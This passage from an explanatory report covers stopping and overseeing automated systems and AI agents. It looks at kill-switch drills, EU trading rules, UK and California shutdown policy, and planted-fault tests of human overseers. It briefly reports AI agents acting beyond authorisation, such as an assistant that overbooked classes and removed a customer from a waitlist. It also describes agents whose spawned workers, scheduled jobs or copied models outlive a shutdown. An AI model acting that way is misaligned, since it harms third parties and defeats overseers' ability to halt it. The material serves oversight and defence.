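| Test in a separate environment | Whether the mechanism works on a copy, including under heavy load | Whether the real system matches the copy; whether the holder has access to the real one | Building and updating the copy; false confidence if it differs |
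| Announced live stop | Whether the real mechanism works, how long it takes, and whether the system restarts | Detection, notification and most of the decision | A short interruption; a failed restart |
| Unannounced live stop | The whole time to halt for one scenario at one hour | Other scenarios and other hours | An interruption nobody has prepared for; staff may take steps that do real damage |

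An unannounced drill should surprise the holder, but at the payment firm the financial controller and the bank should know about it beforehand. The observer needs a way to end the drill at once. Staff should treat every alarm as real until the observer tells them otherwise, because people who are drilled often may mistake a real incident for another exercise. An agreed phrase that means "this is not a drill" helps prevent this.

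Some systems are too dangerous to stop for practice. A chemical plant can run an unannounced drill up to the point where the operator reaches for the shutdown control, and engineers can test the control separately during planned maintenance. This leaves some doubt about whether the whole sequence would work, but that may be better than causing a chemical release during an exercise.

A five-minute hold at the payment firm delays payments by only five minutes, so the firm can run an announced live stop every month and a few unannounced ones a year, mostly at night. It should also test the stop after every change to the software. Knight began installing its new software on 27 July, so the fault was at most five days old when the market opened on 1 August. A monthly test would most likely have taken place before the fault existed.

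### False alarms and restarts

If every drill calls for a stop, a holder who always presses the button gets a perfect score without reading the screen. Some drills should therefore raise an alarm that does not justify a stop. The observer might phone the duty engineer at night, pose as a supplier and report an unexpected payment. The firm's register requires a stop only if staff cannot match such a payment to an order, and this payment has a valid order. The engineer should find it, leave the queue running and write down the reason. The observer should time this as well, because an engineer who spends 25 minutes on a false alarm has little time left if a real one arrives meanwhile.

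A false alarm in a drill should come with evidence that the alarm is false, such as the order in this case, and the holder should be able to find it. Otherwise the drill will teach people to explain alarms away, as Enbridge's control room staff did. The firm also shouldn't criticise an engineer who holds the queue unnecessarily, because an unnecessary hold does little harm. Refusal matters more for the block at the bank, and a good test of it is a phone call from a stranger who demands the block but cannot prove who they are.

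The drill should continue until the system is running normally again, partly because holders who doubt that it will restart are likely to hesitate before stopping it. At the payment firm, the engineer first tries to release the queue. This attempt should fail, because only the financial controller may release it. The controller then compares the queue with the bank's records and releases it, and the observer checks that each payment went out exactly once.

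Someone must also remove whatever the drill left behind. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and its automatic price quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from other systems, and the router failed less than a year later.

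### What the trading rules require

The European Commission's Regulation 2017/589, which requires algorithmic trading firms to test their emergency contacts, also requires them to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12, an investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can stop the orders causing a problem and leave the rest running.

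Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone Knight's position, because the firm had already completed 4 million trades. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring firms to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. Firms must have a policy on when to use the kill functionality and be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. The plans must also cover timely resumption where appropriate, and firms must review and test these arrangements every year.

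Article 10 requires firms to stress test their trading systems and several controls, including the kill functionality, every year. The test must run at no less than twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This is sensible because people need the stop most when the system is overloaded, which is when Knight's monitoring screen lagged. Doubling may still be too little for a fault that can turn 212 orders into millions.

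These rules leave firms considerable discretion. The stress tests must not affect the live trading system, so a firm can pass them without stopping it. Article 14 does not specify whether the yearly test must include a live stop, and Article 12 does not define "immediately" in seconds. Even if every yearly test found the fault, a broken stop would go unnoticed for six months on average. The trading controls that Citigroup's technicians disabled in January 2021 were off for four months, and a yearly test on a random date would have had a one in three chance of falling within that period.

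### Stopping an AI agent and what it has set going

Confirmation is usually the shortest stage for a trading firm, which can ask the exchange whether any of its orders remain. Confirming that an AI agent has stopped is much harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

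The NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that staff may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between the agents and the model they run on.

Killing an agent's program stops it on one machine only. Instructions the agent has already sent and jobs it has scheduled still go ahead, as at the payment firm. If the agent started a second agent on another server, the second agent keeps running. Outside services may keep the agent's login session open, and another program that holds the agent's key can keep using it. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts any program that stops, so the agent may be running again within seconds.

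Each of the NCSC's extra measures deals with some of this. Cutting the link to the model stops every agent that depends on it from choosing new actions, including agents that staff have forgotten. Cutting network access stops the agents from sending anything further. Neither affects a job that an outside service has already accepted, so staff have to contact that service or revoke the permission it acts under.

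Shutting down an automated system cannot reverse some of its effects. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government cyber agency, describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

A drill can check for these leftovers. The observer gives a test agent harmless tasks: to write the time to a file every ten seconds, schedule a message for the next morning, start a second agent, and stay logged in to a test account. The holder then stops the agent, using controls that don't depend on its cooperation. The observer checks whether the file is still growing, the second agent is still active and the session still accepts commands, then waits to see if the message arrives in the morning. If the agents can schedule tasks a week ahead,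 the observer has to watch for a week, even if the holder stopped the agent in two minutes.

The NCSC also says organisations may want to run agents in office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It is reasonable to require a successful night drill before extending the hours, because a daytime drill doesn't include the time it takes to wake the engineer.

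### California's proposed shutdown duty

California legislators may soon consider whether developers of powerful AI models should have to prove that they can shut the models down. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked state officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff, among other measures, and to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself require companies to build a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly and fully.

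AI safety recommendations for California, published on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly be the one to sign or veto them.

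A duty to demonstrate a shutdown is stricter than SB 1047's duty to keep the ability to shut down, because a company could claim the ability without ever having tried it. Jason Goldman, one of the experts, said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down". Reliability is hard to establish from one demonstration, especially one held on a weekday morning with the engineers already at their desks, which would test little beyond the action and confirmation stages. A law that required unannounced tests and set a maximum time to halt would be much stronger.

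The state's own power to order a shutdown would be slow by comparison. The panel also recommends that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days at present. If officials learned of an incident only from such a report, two days could pass before they began deciding whether to order a shutdown, and the company would then have to carry it out. The power therefore seems suited to a company that keeps a dangerous model running for days or weeks. In a faster incident, the company's own staff or an automatic control has to stop the model.

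### No universal switch

Some people doubt that a shutoff for advanced AI is a coherent idea. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies could turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework* quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". Companies are instead combining several defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources they need. OpenAI told Axios that it wants shutdown procedures for severe problems to be fully autonomous, which would remove the wait for a person to respond and decide.

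The objection is right about a universal switch, but most organisations don't need one. The payment firm needs to stop its own agents from paying suppliers, not turn off a language model worldwide, and it controls the queue, the agents' keys and the instructions it gives its bank. It can test each of these controls on an ordinary night. If another company hosts the agents' model, the firm can revoke its own key to that service and check that the next request fails.

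A developer has a harder job, because its model may serve thousands of customers from several data centres. It can still list the places where the model runs, time the shutdown of one, and estimate how long the rest would take. The list matters more than the timing, because if someone has copied the model to computers the developer doesn't know about, the copy can keep running even when the drill succeeds everywhere on the list.

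## What intervention records and planted errors can show

An auditor asks a company for six months of intervention records and receives an empty log, although the company's AI agents took 1.2 million actions in that time. The log could be empty because the agents were safe or because the people overseeing them had stopped paying attention. To tell which is true, the auditor first has to estimate how many events should have led to a halt.

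### When an empty log is evidence

Suppose one action in 50,000 calls for a halt. The auditor would expect 24 such events in 1.2 million actions, and overseers who catch half of them would halt the system about 12 times. If the events are independent, the chance of no halts is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million. With no halts on record, the auditor can safely conclude that this company's overseers catch far fewer than half.

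If only one action in 2 million calls for a halt, the auditor would expect 0.6 such actions over the period the log covers. Even an overseer who catches everything would then have a 55 per cent chance (e^(−0.6)) of an empty log, so the auditor can learn almost nothing about the overseers from it.

More generally, if an auditor expects μ events and the overseer catches a share *c* of them, the chance of an empty log is e^(−μc), which is below 5 per cent when μ*c* exceeds 3. If the log is empty when 24 events were expected, the auditor can therefore rule out any catch rate above 12.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With fewer than three expected events, the auditor cannot rule out even an overseer who catches every event. At one event per 2 million actions, this company would need 6 million actions, or two and a half years of records, to expect three events.

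The calculation assumes that events occur independently, which is often false. If one corrupted supplier file causes twelve bad payments, the 24 events may be only two incidents. An overseer who catches half of all incidents would make one halt on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of making none. The auditor should therefore count incidents rather than individual bad actions.

It also assumes that somebody has measured the event rate without relying on the overseers. If the company estimates the rate from its own halts, the system will look perfect when overseers miss everything. If the true rate is a tenth of what the auditor believes, an overseer who catches half the events has a 30 per cent chance of an empty log, instead of 6 in a million.

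Measuring the rate by random sampling takes a lot of work, because at one event in 50,000 actions a reviewer would have to check 150,000 to find three. Comparing every payment with bank statements and supplier complaints, and checking large or unusual payments by hand, takes less work but gives only a minimum. Reviewers will find more cases by reading the full logs of jobs that went wrong. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or an automated check had flagged a problem in only 31 per cent, so a company that counted flags would have missed more than two-thirds of the failures.

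### Sixty halts, two supervisors

A log that records many halts can also be misleading. Suppose the company groups its 1.2 million actions into 12,000 batches, of which 24 need to be stopped. Two supervisors each review all 12,000 batches, and each stops 60.

| | Batches that needed a stop | Batches that were fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor stopped | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| First supervisor let through | 6 | 11,934 | 11,940 |
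| Second supervisor stopped | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Second supervisor let through | 21 | 11,919 | 11,940 |

The first supervisor caught 75 per cent of the bad batches and the second caught 12.5 per cent, but their logs contain the same number of halts. Their false-alarm rates are also nearly the same, at 0.35 and 0.48 per cent of the good batches.

By investigating each halt, the company can work out how many were justified. It would find that 42 of the first supervisor's 60 halts were needless, but criticising the supervisor for this would be a mistake if a halt costs a few late fees and a missed error costs €200,000. The company also has to know how many bad batches each supervisor let through, which the log of halts does not record. One way to find out is to plant errors, because whoever plants them knows how many there were.

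### Threat images at airports

A seeded fault is a known error that someone plants in the stream of work to test whether the overseer catches it. Airports have used the method for decades. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, which many countries require. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately displays a message that the picture was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

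According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not using the system in 2003 but planned to activate it with many more images than before. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that airports' results were incomplete in every financial year from 2009 to 2014 because software was incompatible and data were not uploaded automatically. TSA has since sent its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing data.

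After analysing several months of results in 2017, TSA concluded that the images help to keep screeners vigilant but don't show what training they need, because the software inserts threats at random.

Testing programmes, like the posts they test, can lapse without anyone noticing. GAO (2014) found that TSA required airports to hold checkpoint drills with dummy bombs but did not enforce the requirement, or collect or analyse the results. To catch such lapses, a firm should compare the number of faults it planted each month with the number it meant to plant.

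### How to plant a fault

The payment firm from the earlier examples could draw its first planted errors from the triggers in its authority register and the errors it has actually suffered. It might plant a duplicate invoice under a new number, a supplier's bank details with one digit changed, or an invoice with no delivery note. The last kind is especially useful because missing information is hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. Human overseers may have different blind spots, but a test that consists only of wrong numbers will probably overstate how well they catch errors.

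The planted errors should also vary in how hard they are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55 per cent when it was off by four. An organisation could therefore raise its catch rate just by planting bigger errors.

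Next, the firm has to keep the faults secret, which has proved hard for TSA. Its agents also carry fake weapons through checkpoints. Some of these testers work at the airport, and others come from headquarters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a later report with the same title, compared the two groups' results from thousands of tests. At checkpoints, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy data. One screener told GAO's staff that colleagues often recognised a test because the airport used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests.

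A separate TSA inspection office took more care. It told the airport's security director about the tests only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after one round because word of the tests would spread. It also discarded results from officers who had seen the same test item before. The payment firm could copy most of this by having someone outside accounts payable create the faults and submit them at random times through the same channels as real invoices.

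The firm also has to make sure that a missed fault does no harm, because a planted invoice, unlike a projected image of a gun, could lead to a real payment. Each planted invoice should be payable to an account that the firm owns, as in its drills, and the person who planted it should remove it shortly before it leaves the queue. If a supervisor holds the queue, genuine payments wait as well, so the planter must be on hand to confirm that it was a test once the supervisor has acted. Someone should then check that no test invoice remains in the ledger.

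The last step is scoring. A supervisor passes by holding the queue before the payment would have left, because noticing the error without acting would not have stopped a real payment. The firm should record the time taken, score each type of error and each shift separately, and count needless holds on clean batches.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a supervisor's catch rate. A supervisor who catches 14 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 46 and 88 per cent. If the supervisor catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60–79 per cent. Relying on natural errors gives a much rougher estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a random sample of 100 items that contains two defects, where a single miss changes the catch rate by 50 percentage points.

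As with the random phone calls, five tests are usually enough to expose a serious failure. An auditor who has an empty intervention log and doesn't know how often intervention was needed can therefore learn more from planting five well-made faults than from six months of records.

Someone then has to act on the misses. From 2015 to September 2018, TSA inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By the end of that period the process had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

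### Are planted faults like real ones?

Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. The same doubt applies to any test that uses planted errors. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference for software with a coincident-failure ratio. It divides the share of the builder's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that the checker misses. If payment supervisors miss 60 per cent of the agents' real errors but only 30 per cent of planted ones, the ratio is 2 and the test makes the supervisors look better than they are.

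To calculate it, the firm needs a reasonable number of real errors found by other means, such as supplier complaints. A firm with too few can still use each real error that got through as a model for the next planted one.

### Does planting faults help people notice real ones?

Planted faults could also make overseers better at their job. Earlier experiments showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but were much more reluctant to report them. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts towards reluctance, so the average may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

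The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. If a supervisor's needless holds disappear from the log over a year, the supervisor may have become more accurate or may have stopped holding anything.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets counteracts the reluctance. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one image in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra images that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students also found more of the ordinary Ts, with no increase in false alarms. In a version with two possible targets, the students got no better at finding the letter that never appeared in the extra images. A firm that plants only duplicate invoices should therefore not expect its supervisors to get better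 at spotting altered bank details.

Becker and colleagues planted 50 targets alongside 25 ordinary ones. A firm with one real error in 50,000 actions could not do the same without overwhelming its staff with tests. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images into breast screening was no better than having each scan screened twice. Planted faults are well worth using to measure oversight, but it would be unwise to rely on them to improve it.

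Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report a target when they learned the result after every image, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. This suggests that the payment firm should tell supervisors about each planted fault, whether they caught or missed it, but not send a message of approval after every clean batch.

The organisation should also spread the planted errors over the year. If it plants fifty in one week and none the rest of the year, supervisors will soon notice that errors are common that week, and their score will reflect only how they performed that week.

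### How often people catch AI errors

Few experiments have measured how well people catch errors by AI agents, and in those so far, people have done poorly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39 per cent.

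Participants mostly didn't realise what they had missed. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor who asks overseers whether they are checking carefully will therefore learn little. Experience of working with AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent.

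In two of the tasks, the checks failed visibly and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after such a failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a visible failure may not keep people alert for long.

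In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings that the experts checked were wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Faults are much rarer in the 12,000 batches in the table above, so supervisors with the same rates would catch about 11 faulty batches and make about 1,200 needless stops, or six or seven every day. Any firm would soon tell its supervisors to stop less often, and they would then miss more faults. A seeded-fault test in which a quarter of the items are faulty can therefore make an unworkable arrangement look acceptable.

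People may detect a smaller share of natural errors than of planted ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents in the first two experiments, and 26 per cent in the third. These rates can't be compared fairly with those from planted tests, because the agents also checked each other's work and may have caught many errors before the person could.

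A better display doesn't necessarily make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Most of these people were checking finished work in a study, not monitoring a live system for months. Professional overseers with more at stake may do better, or they may do worse because real errors are rarer. Until a firm has tested its own staff, it should probably not assume that they catch more than half of errors.

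### Four indicators, none yet validated

Ghanem suggests several indicators of whether people are overseeing an AI system effectively. Organisations can get the four in this table from records or tests, but each can mislead.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded faults, over time | The rate is low or falling | Easy or familiar faults raise it |
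| Override rate, compared with the machine's measured error rate | Far fewer overrides than errors | Overseers may override the wrong outputs |
| Median review time, compared with the time available | Reviews are too short for a competent person to do the work | A screen can be open with nobody reading it |
| Halt drills in the log, with the time to halt | No recent drill, or a time longer than the consequence horizon | An announced drill barely tests detection |

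The override rate limits the share of errors an overseer can catch. If 2 per cent of a machine's outputs are wrong and the overseer overrides 0.1 per cent of outputs, the overseer catches at most one error in twenty. An override rate of 2 per cent wouldn't show that the overseer catches every error, because some or all of the overridden outputs could be correct.

Ghanem claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its output. This is too strong, because even a perfect overseer will often have nothing to override if errors are rare enough.

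There is some experimental support for using review time as a measure of attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that difference is presumably the time spent fixing the code. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading. A firm that measures attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward reviewers who miss more defects.

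Ghanem proposes these four measures but reports no experiment of his own. Nobody seems to have shown that organisations with good scores on all four stop more real incidents. The seeded-fault catch rate is the most useful because it comes closest to measuring whether staff would stop a real incident, so it is the best choice for a firm that can use only one.

### Toyota's cord

Workers in car factories use one form of stop all the time. At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights up the workstation's number and plays a tune. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that pulling the cord doesn't immediately stop the line. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point.

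Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) cites a BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, citing Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky plant, puts the Toyota figure much higher, at 5,000 pulls a day. The Toyota figures may differ because they come from different years or count different things. Either way, frequent pulls are normal there. Graban writes in *Psychological Safety* that visitors to Toyota plants hear the chimes almost continually.

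Lean Blog attributes the low number at Ford to fear and mistrust. That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the plants built different vehicles and Ford's workers may have had other ways to call for help. Taiichi Ohno, who helped develop Toyota's production system, reportedly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad, and an auditor who finds an empty intervention log has to consider the same two possibilities.

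A change is easier to detect when the normal rate is high. If cord pulls at Georgetown were independent, chance alone would rarely move the weekly count of 2,000 by more than about 90 either way, so a fall to 1,800 would need an explanation, such as better parts, slower production, or a new manager who dislikes interruptions. If the average were two pulls a week, chance alone would produce a week with none 13 per cent of the time. None of these accounts documents a fall at Toyota, so the idea that one would serve as a warning is inferred from the arithmetic.

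The payment firm could create a similar signal by letting clerks hold a single payment and ask a colleague about it. If they normally did this 200 times a month, a drop to 100 would be obvious long before anyone needed to halt the whole queue. The firm would need enough people to answer, because clerks will probably stop asking if their questions go unanswered for a day. One Toyota plant in Japan had about one team leader for every eight workers, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012).

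### When people work to the measure

When managers judge overseers by a number, the overseers have an incentive to hit that number. If the payment firm required one halt a week, a supervisor could meet the target by holding a harmless batch each week without reading anything. A bonus for uninterrupted service would discourage necessary halts. The firm should set neither a minimum nor a maximum target for the number of halts.

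A target for the seeded-fault catch rate is harder to meet dishonestly, but the firm must also check false alarms, for the same reason that some drills should not call for a stop. Overseers can also learn what the tests look like, as the airport screeners did with the bag. If the firm uses the same dummy supplier for every test, supervisors will soon know its name. Ghanem recommends keeping test material confidential and changing it regularly so that people can't prepare for it.

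The firm can check for this by comparing how often supervisors catch each type of fault when it first appears with how often they catch it later. If they catch 90 per cent of familiar faults but 40 per cent of new ones, the lower figure better predicts how they would handle an unfamiliar error.

TSA adopted another partial solution in the 2018 financial year, when it began judging its airport security directors partly on whether local testers' detection rates came close to those of testers from headquarters. Directors could no longer do well on that measure by running easy tests, because those would push the local rate above the headquarters rate. The gap at checkpoints generally narrowed but was still above TSA's limit in the first half of that year. The payment firm could similarly have its bank or a sister company plant a few faults each year, then compare the detection rate with that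 from its own tests.

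## Auditing the arrangement

The payment firm now has a register, a rota, random phone calls, drills and planted invoices, but the people who run them have an interest in good results. An audit is an examination by someone who doesn't run the checks and can report to people senior to those who do.

### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors check whether a control is well designed, whether the organisation put it in place, and whether it worked throughout the audit period. Working in this order saves money, because auditors have no reason to time an engineer's response at 3 a.m. if nobody on the register has the right to stop the system at that hour.

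| Question | Main evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the arrangement well designed? | The register, the rota, the triggers, the estimate of the consequence horizon, and a discussion of one imagined failure from start to finish | Whether anyone follows it |
| Did the organisation put it in place? | A login by each holder, the bank's list of authorised callers, one live stop, and interviews | Whether the same things worked last month, or work at night |
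| Did it work throughout the period? | Random calls, drills and planted faults spread over the year, and logs that the team cannot edit | How holders would act in an emergency unlike any of the tests |

Auditors call a yes to the last question "operating effectiveness", and it is by far the hardest to establish. At Citigroup, several trading controls were off from January to May 2021. An auditor who visited in December 2020 would presumably have found them well designed and working, and annual December visits could have missed the whole lapse.

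A test call in December also can't show who would have answered in March, so for earlier months the auditor has to rely on records made at the time. The best are those the team can't alter, such as the phone company's call records, the login system's log and the bank's list of instructions received. An auditor appointed in January can make test calls all year, but one appointed in December should state in the report that the evidence for the first eleven months consists of records alone.

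A log of software changes helps the auditor decide which dates to examine, such as the day somebody raised a threshold or switched off an alarm. Article 5 of the European Commission's Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to record when they made each material change to their trading software, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The payment firm has no such duty, but it should keep the same record.

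### A programme for one year

In a year's audit of the payment agents, the auditor might come from outside both accounts payable and IT, and choose all the dates and hours.

| When | What the auditor does | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| January | Requests every version of the register from the past year, the rota, the bank mandate, the list of leavers, the log of software changes, and the records of all calls, drills and planted faults, including those that went well | A stop point with no holder at some hour; a holder whose instructions the bank would refuse; a month without records |
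| February | Interviews both payments supervisors, all four duty engineers, a finance manager who acts as deputy and two clerks, each alone, and then their managers | A holder who would ask permission first; a manager who expects to be asked |
| Every month | Compares the rota with the running hours on four days, and on any public holiday or night when the clocks change | Any hour in which the agents ran with no holder on the rota |
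| At random all year | Rings the holder on 29 nights and 29 days, and asks for the number of payments in the queue and whether the hold button is active | Two misses in either set, or one miss whose cause is still present |
| Spring and autumn | Witnesses an announced live stop and the restart | A payment that leaves during the hold or goes out twice afterwards; a restart without the financial controller |
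| Two unannounced nights, one of them shortly before midnight | Plants a duplicate payment to the firm's own account and times all five stages of the halt | A time to halt longer than the consequence horizon |
| After any repair | Repeats the test that failed | The same failure |

The firm and the auditor should agree the thresholds before the first test, including how many misses to tolerate. A firm that fills the post for 99 per cent of its hours still has a 25 per cent chance of missing at least one of 29 calls, so treating any miss as a finding would produce findings against good firms fairly often. If a finding requires two misses, that chance falls to 3 per cent, but a firm with only 90 per cent cover would then avoid a finding about one time in five. The auditor should therefore also investigate every miss, because an engineer's login that expired in the spring is a more serious matter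 than a phone that was out of signal for an hour.

Drills need a stricter threshold, under which a single stop later than the consequence horizon is a finding.

Auditors shouldn't save serious findings for the annual report. If the engineer on call tonight can't pause the queue, the auditor should tell the accountable owner at once, and the firm should either find someone who can or stop the agents until morning.

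Confirming a repair takes roughly as many tests as it would have taken to catch the original fault. If a login failed every time, one successful login is good evidence that somebody has fixed it. But if the alarm failed to wake the engineer one time in five, one success is weak evidence, because the unrepaired alarm would have passed four times in five. It takes 14 successes in a row before the chance of an unrepaired alarm passing every test falls below 5 per cent. Calls that test only the alarm take little effort, so the auditor could make all 14 within a month.

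### One finding, written up

Suppose the auditor rings the duty engineer at 3:20 a.m. on 17 March 2027. The engineer answers within four minutes, logs in and correctly reads out the number of payments, but the hold button is greyed out. The finding might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What should happen | Outside office hours, the IT duty engineer can hold the payment queue at any time. |
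| What the auditor found | On 17 March the engineer on call could see the queue but could not hold it. The login system's log shows that the account lost the permission on 11 January. Since then this engineer had been on call for two full weeks (216 hours) and part of a third. The other three engineers could hold the queue. |
| Why it happened | A quarterly clean-up removes permissions that nobody has used for 90 days. The other engineers had used theirs in drills. The monthly login check recorded whether each engineer could log in, but not whether the hold button was active. |
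| What could have followed | The engineer would have had to wake the deputy, which would have added about 15 minutes to the 27 that the last night drill took. Payments leave the queue after 30 minutes. |
| What the firm will do | The head of IT restored the permission on 17 March and will exempt all stop permissions from the clean-up by 31 March. From April the monthly check will cover the hold button. |
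| How the auditor will test the repair | All four engineers and their deputies will show the auditor an active hold button on the morning after the next clean-up, due on 12 April. |

The dates matter because the auditor has to judge the whole period. The firm repaired the fault within a day of learning about it, but the annual report still has to record that the post was unstaffed for more than 216 hours. The date of the repeat test also matters, because a test on 18 March would show only that someone had restored the permission, and the clean-up could remove it again in April.

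Auditors often write something vaguer, such as "access management should be strengthened", which a firm can satisfy by issuing a new policy. The head of IT may object that the deputy had access all along. The auditor should print that objection beside the finding so readers can compare it with the 42 minutes a stop would have taken.

### Yearly reviews in trading firms

European and American regulators both require trading firms to review their controls every year, but they assign the responsibility differently. Under Article 9 of Regulation 2017/589, an algorithmic trading firm assesses its own algorithms, governance, continuity arrangements and overall compliance. Its risk management function writes a validation report, with help from staff with technical knowledge, and informs the compliance function of any deficiencies. Internal auditors then audit the report, and senior management approves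 it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies the report identifies. The yearly review also includes a stress test of the kill functionality.

This chain sends bad news to several departments, which makes it harder for any one of them to hide it. But Article 9 requires internal auditors to audit the report, not to repeat the tests behind it. If the self-assessment wrongly records that the emergency contacts answered, everyone who reviews it later may approve the mistake. A firm without an internal audit function can skip the audit, and the article sets no deadline for repairs.

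The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest if the risk management function does the real-time monitoring, as Article 16 allows, because the same department then writes the report on whether the monitoring works. In that case, the firm's internal auditors should make some test calls of their own.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the American counterpart, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC was worried about speed and calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million in orders if nobody noticed for two minutes. It also understood that some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name and relied on the customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

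The rule therefore requires brokers to keep the controls under their own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. At least once a year, they must review the controls' overall effectiveness, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive must then certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

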